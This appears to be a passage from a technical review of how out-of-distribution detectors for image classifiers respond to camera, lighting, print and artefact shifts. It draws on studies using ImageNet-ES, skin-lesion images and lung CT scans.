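ViM's weakness also appears in software tests. When Lee and colleagues tested DART, strong corruptions lowered ViM's average AUROC with an ImageNet classifier from 0.876 to 0.303 but barely affected ODIN's. The pattern did not hold on their corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where ViM scored 0.629 and MSP 0.616. Lee and colleagues also measured the detection of new classes, whereas Baek and colleagues measured the detection of errors. The two studies' agreement on ImageNet is a reason to distrust ViM under photometric shift, but it does not show that software tests predict scores on real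 recaptures.

### Can software imitate the camera?

Training experiments give more direct evidence that software and camera shifts differ. Baek and colleagues added AugMix and another strong augmentation method to the training of a ResNet-50 that already used basic colour changes. Accuracy on the software corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half the training images with real recaptures, without digital colour changes, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

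More realistic software can close much of this gap. In *ImageNet-sES*, Kim, Baek and Kim (2026) trained a separate image-translation network for each of 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings. Each network learned from 200 ordinary photographs and recaptures made at its combination. They then applied the networks to 800 new photographs to produce 102,400 simulated recaptures.

The simulations resembled the real recaptures closely. In two-dimensional maps of a network's early features for one class, the centre of the real recaptures lay four to six times closer to the centre of the simulated ones than to that of ImageNet-C images. Such maps distort distances, so the effect on training is better evidence:

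| Half of the training images replaced with | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.6% | 12.3% |
| Simulated recaptures | 54.7% | 16.0% |
| Real recaptures | 55.5% | 17.6% |

ImageNet-ES-Diverse is a follow-up with more lighting conditions. The simulations provided most of the benefit of real recaptures on both test sets, though a smaller share on ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

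Kim and colleagues did not test any OOD detector, and images equally useful for training can still receive different OOD scores. Some of their simulated changes were too weak, which would make a shift look milder than its label, and others had false colours. Detectors can also score generated images as unusually familiar, as Mondal and colleagues found with BigGAN. Each simulated image has a real counterpart with the same subject and settings, so it would be straightforward to compare detector scores directly on the pairs.

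### What the screen or print adds

Recapturing images introduces its own changes. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) points out that ImageNet-ES displays images on a television, which emits light, whereas ImageNet-ES-Diverse uses prints, which reflect the light in the room. This may be why switching the lamps on or off in ImageNet-ES changed accuracy under automatic exposure by only 2.4 to 4.4 points.

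In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the recapture procedure affects accuracy. They reprinted 20 pictures from ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them in four ways, with the same lighting levels and manual exposure settings each time. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 classifier configurations. Lens is a method that chooses the exposure using the classifier's confidence.

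| Procedure | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points in the wide view. A user could easily mistake this gain for an effect of lighting or camera settings. Lens also lost its 21-point advantage in all four new procedures, so the recapture method can change which approach looks best. Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause, because their camera, lights and printing all differed from those of the original benchmark. In a small test with four physical objects, automatic exposure again beat Lens, scoring 62.5% to Lens's 51.4%.

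These figures measure accuracy rather than OOD detection. But Lens uses classifier confidence, as MSP does, so the ranking of detectors on ImageNet-ES may also depend partly on the screen. Repeating that comparison with larger prints or real objects would test this.

### Red ink and black ink

Clinical images can contain artefacts that researchers did not add, such as surgical ink or a colour chart beside a mole. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detection methods usually identify such artefacts better when their colour is similar to that of the region the classifier uses. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

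Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks that used images from the public collections ISIC (skin lesions), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and MVTec-AD (industrial parts). They labelled 11,355 images by artefact colour and trained the classifiers on images without the artefacts. For a skin-lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

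On the skin images, when the artefact's colour did not resemble the lesion's, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for the 17 feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for 13 detectors based mainly on the classifier's output. Feature-based detectors lost about 12 points on ink but only about 2 on colour charts.

Red charts might appear in different kinds of photographs from blue ones, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. All 17 feature-based detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts, by an average of 3.7 points, so a simple difference between photographs cannot fully explain the effect for charts. The control did not include ink, where the effect was much larger.

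In a separate experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in X-rays, then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. The classifiers use the heart region, and when the researchers darkened it in the training images, the Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better. This is good evidence that the training task affects which artefacts a detector detects, although the squares were artificial.

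The missed artefacts lowered the skin classifier's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black ink, so a detector meant to catch errors needs to respond to both.

Colour differences between artefacts tended to lie in the directions in which training images vary most (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions, so a large change in colour may add little to the score. As a remedy, Anthony and colleagues remove the five directions that best distinguish lesion-like from other artefact colours:

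h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

Here h is the feature vector, the columns of U are the five directions and I is the identity matrix. Directions learned from colour charts reduced the performance gap on ink for several feature-based detectors. The method needs labelled examples of artefacts in both colour groups. A smaller gap is an improvement only if black ink becomes easier to detect, because the gap would also shrink if red ink became harder to detect.

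Random colour changes during training were less dependable. Strong changes narrowed the gap for the nearest-neighbour detector, widened it for another feature-based detector and lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points. Ink and charts cover only part of an image, so these results do not show how detectors respond when the whole image fades.

### Lung scans and graded changes

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, studied how a Mahalanobis score changes with the strength of a shift in chest scans of Covid-19 patients. Their network does segmentation, so it outlines the diseased tissue instead of assigning a class to the scan. When a scan is rotated, the outline should rotate with it, whereas a classifier's label should stay the same. The results therefore apply to image classifiers only by analogy.

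The network was trained on 160 chest CT scans. González and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance for overlapping blocks of each scan, using features from the middle of the network, and averaged the distances into one score. They then used software to alter 39 test scans at three strengths, either with artefacts such as noise, blur and ghosting or with affine transformations.

The score increased with artefact strength across the three levels. For affine changes, the medium and strong levels gave similar scores, probably because their settings were close. The rotation limit was 5° at the weak level, 8° at medium and 9° at strong, and the translation limit was the same at medium and strong. The similar scores do not show that the score stops responding to larger rotations. Weak changes caused some poor outlines that the detector failed to flag.

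The same detector's results on scans altered in software can be compared with its results on scans from other sources. Its threshold accepts at least 95% of the training scans.

| Scans to be flagged | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Flagged by Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software artefacts | 0.55 | 0.83 | 55% |
| Software affine changes | 0.56 | 0.89 | 76% |
| Two other public collections | 0.61 | 0.96 | 96% |
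| One hospital, Covid-19 patients | 0.86 | 0.93 | 86% |
| One hospital, other patients | 0.87 | 0.92 | 82% |

The detector identified scans from other sources more easily than scans altered by software. But scans from other sources may differ in scanner, patients and how radiologists drew the outlines, and González and colleagues could not tell which difference caused the detector to flag them. The detector also flagged 86% of the hospital's Covid-19 scans, even though the network had been trained on that disease and outlined some of them well. This suits a user who wants to know about every new source of scans, but causes needless alarms for one who wants to catch only errors.

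### Combined faults and missing measurements

Real faults often combine several changes. Raising the ISO brightens an image but can also add noise, and a slow shutter can brighten it while blurring anything that moves. Combined changes may cancel in a detector's score. For example, noise and lost contrast push likelihood scores in opposite directions, so a dim, noisy photograph could receive an ordinary score, and testing one change at a time would miss this.

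Recorded changes are also harder to grade by severity. The camera records its exact settings, but their effect on the image depends on the lighting, the subject and the camera's own processing. The steps in ImageNet-ES are too large to show how a detector responds when a lamp slowly dims.

There is even less evidence on geometric shifts. Baek and colleagues kept the composition of each image fixed, and González and colleagues rotated their scans in software. A better test would be to tilt a real camera in steps of one degree and record the classifier's accuracy and each detector's score at every step. Real scenery would fill the corners of each image, so comparing the results with those from software rotation would show how much of the response to software rotation comes from artificial borders.

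Monitoring data from a deployed classifier would show how often faults occur naturally, which a staged experiment cannot measure. If the records combined OOD scores with maintenance logs and labels checked later, an engineer could count both missed faults and false alarms. None of the studies above uses such records, and it is unclear from them whether any operator has published any.
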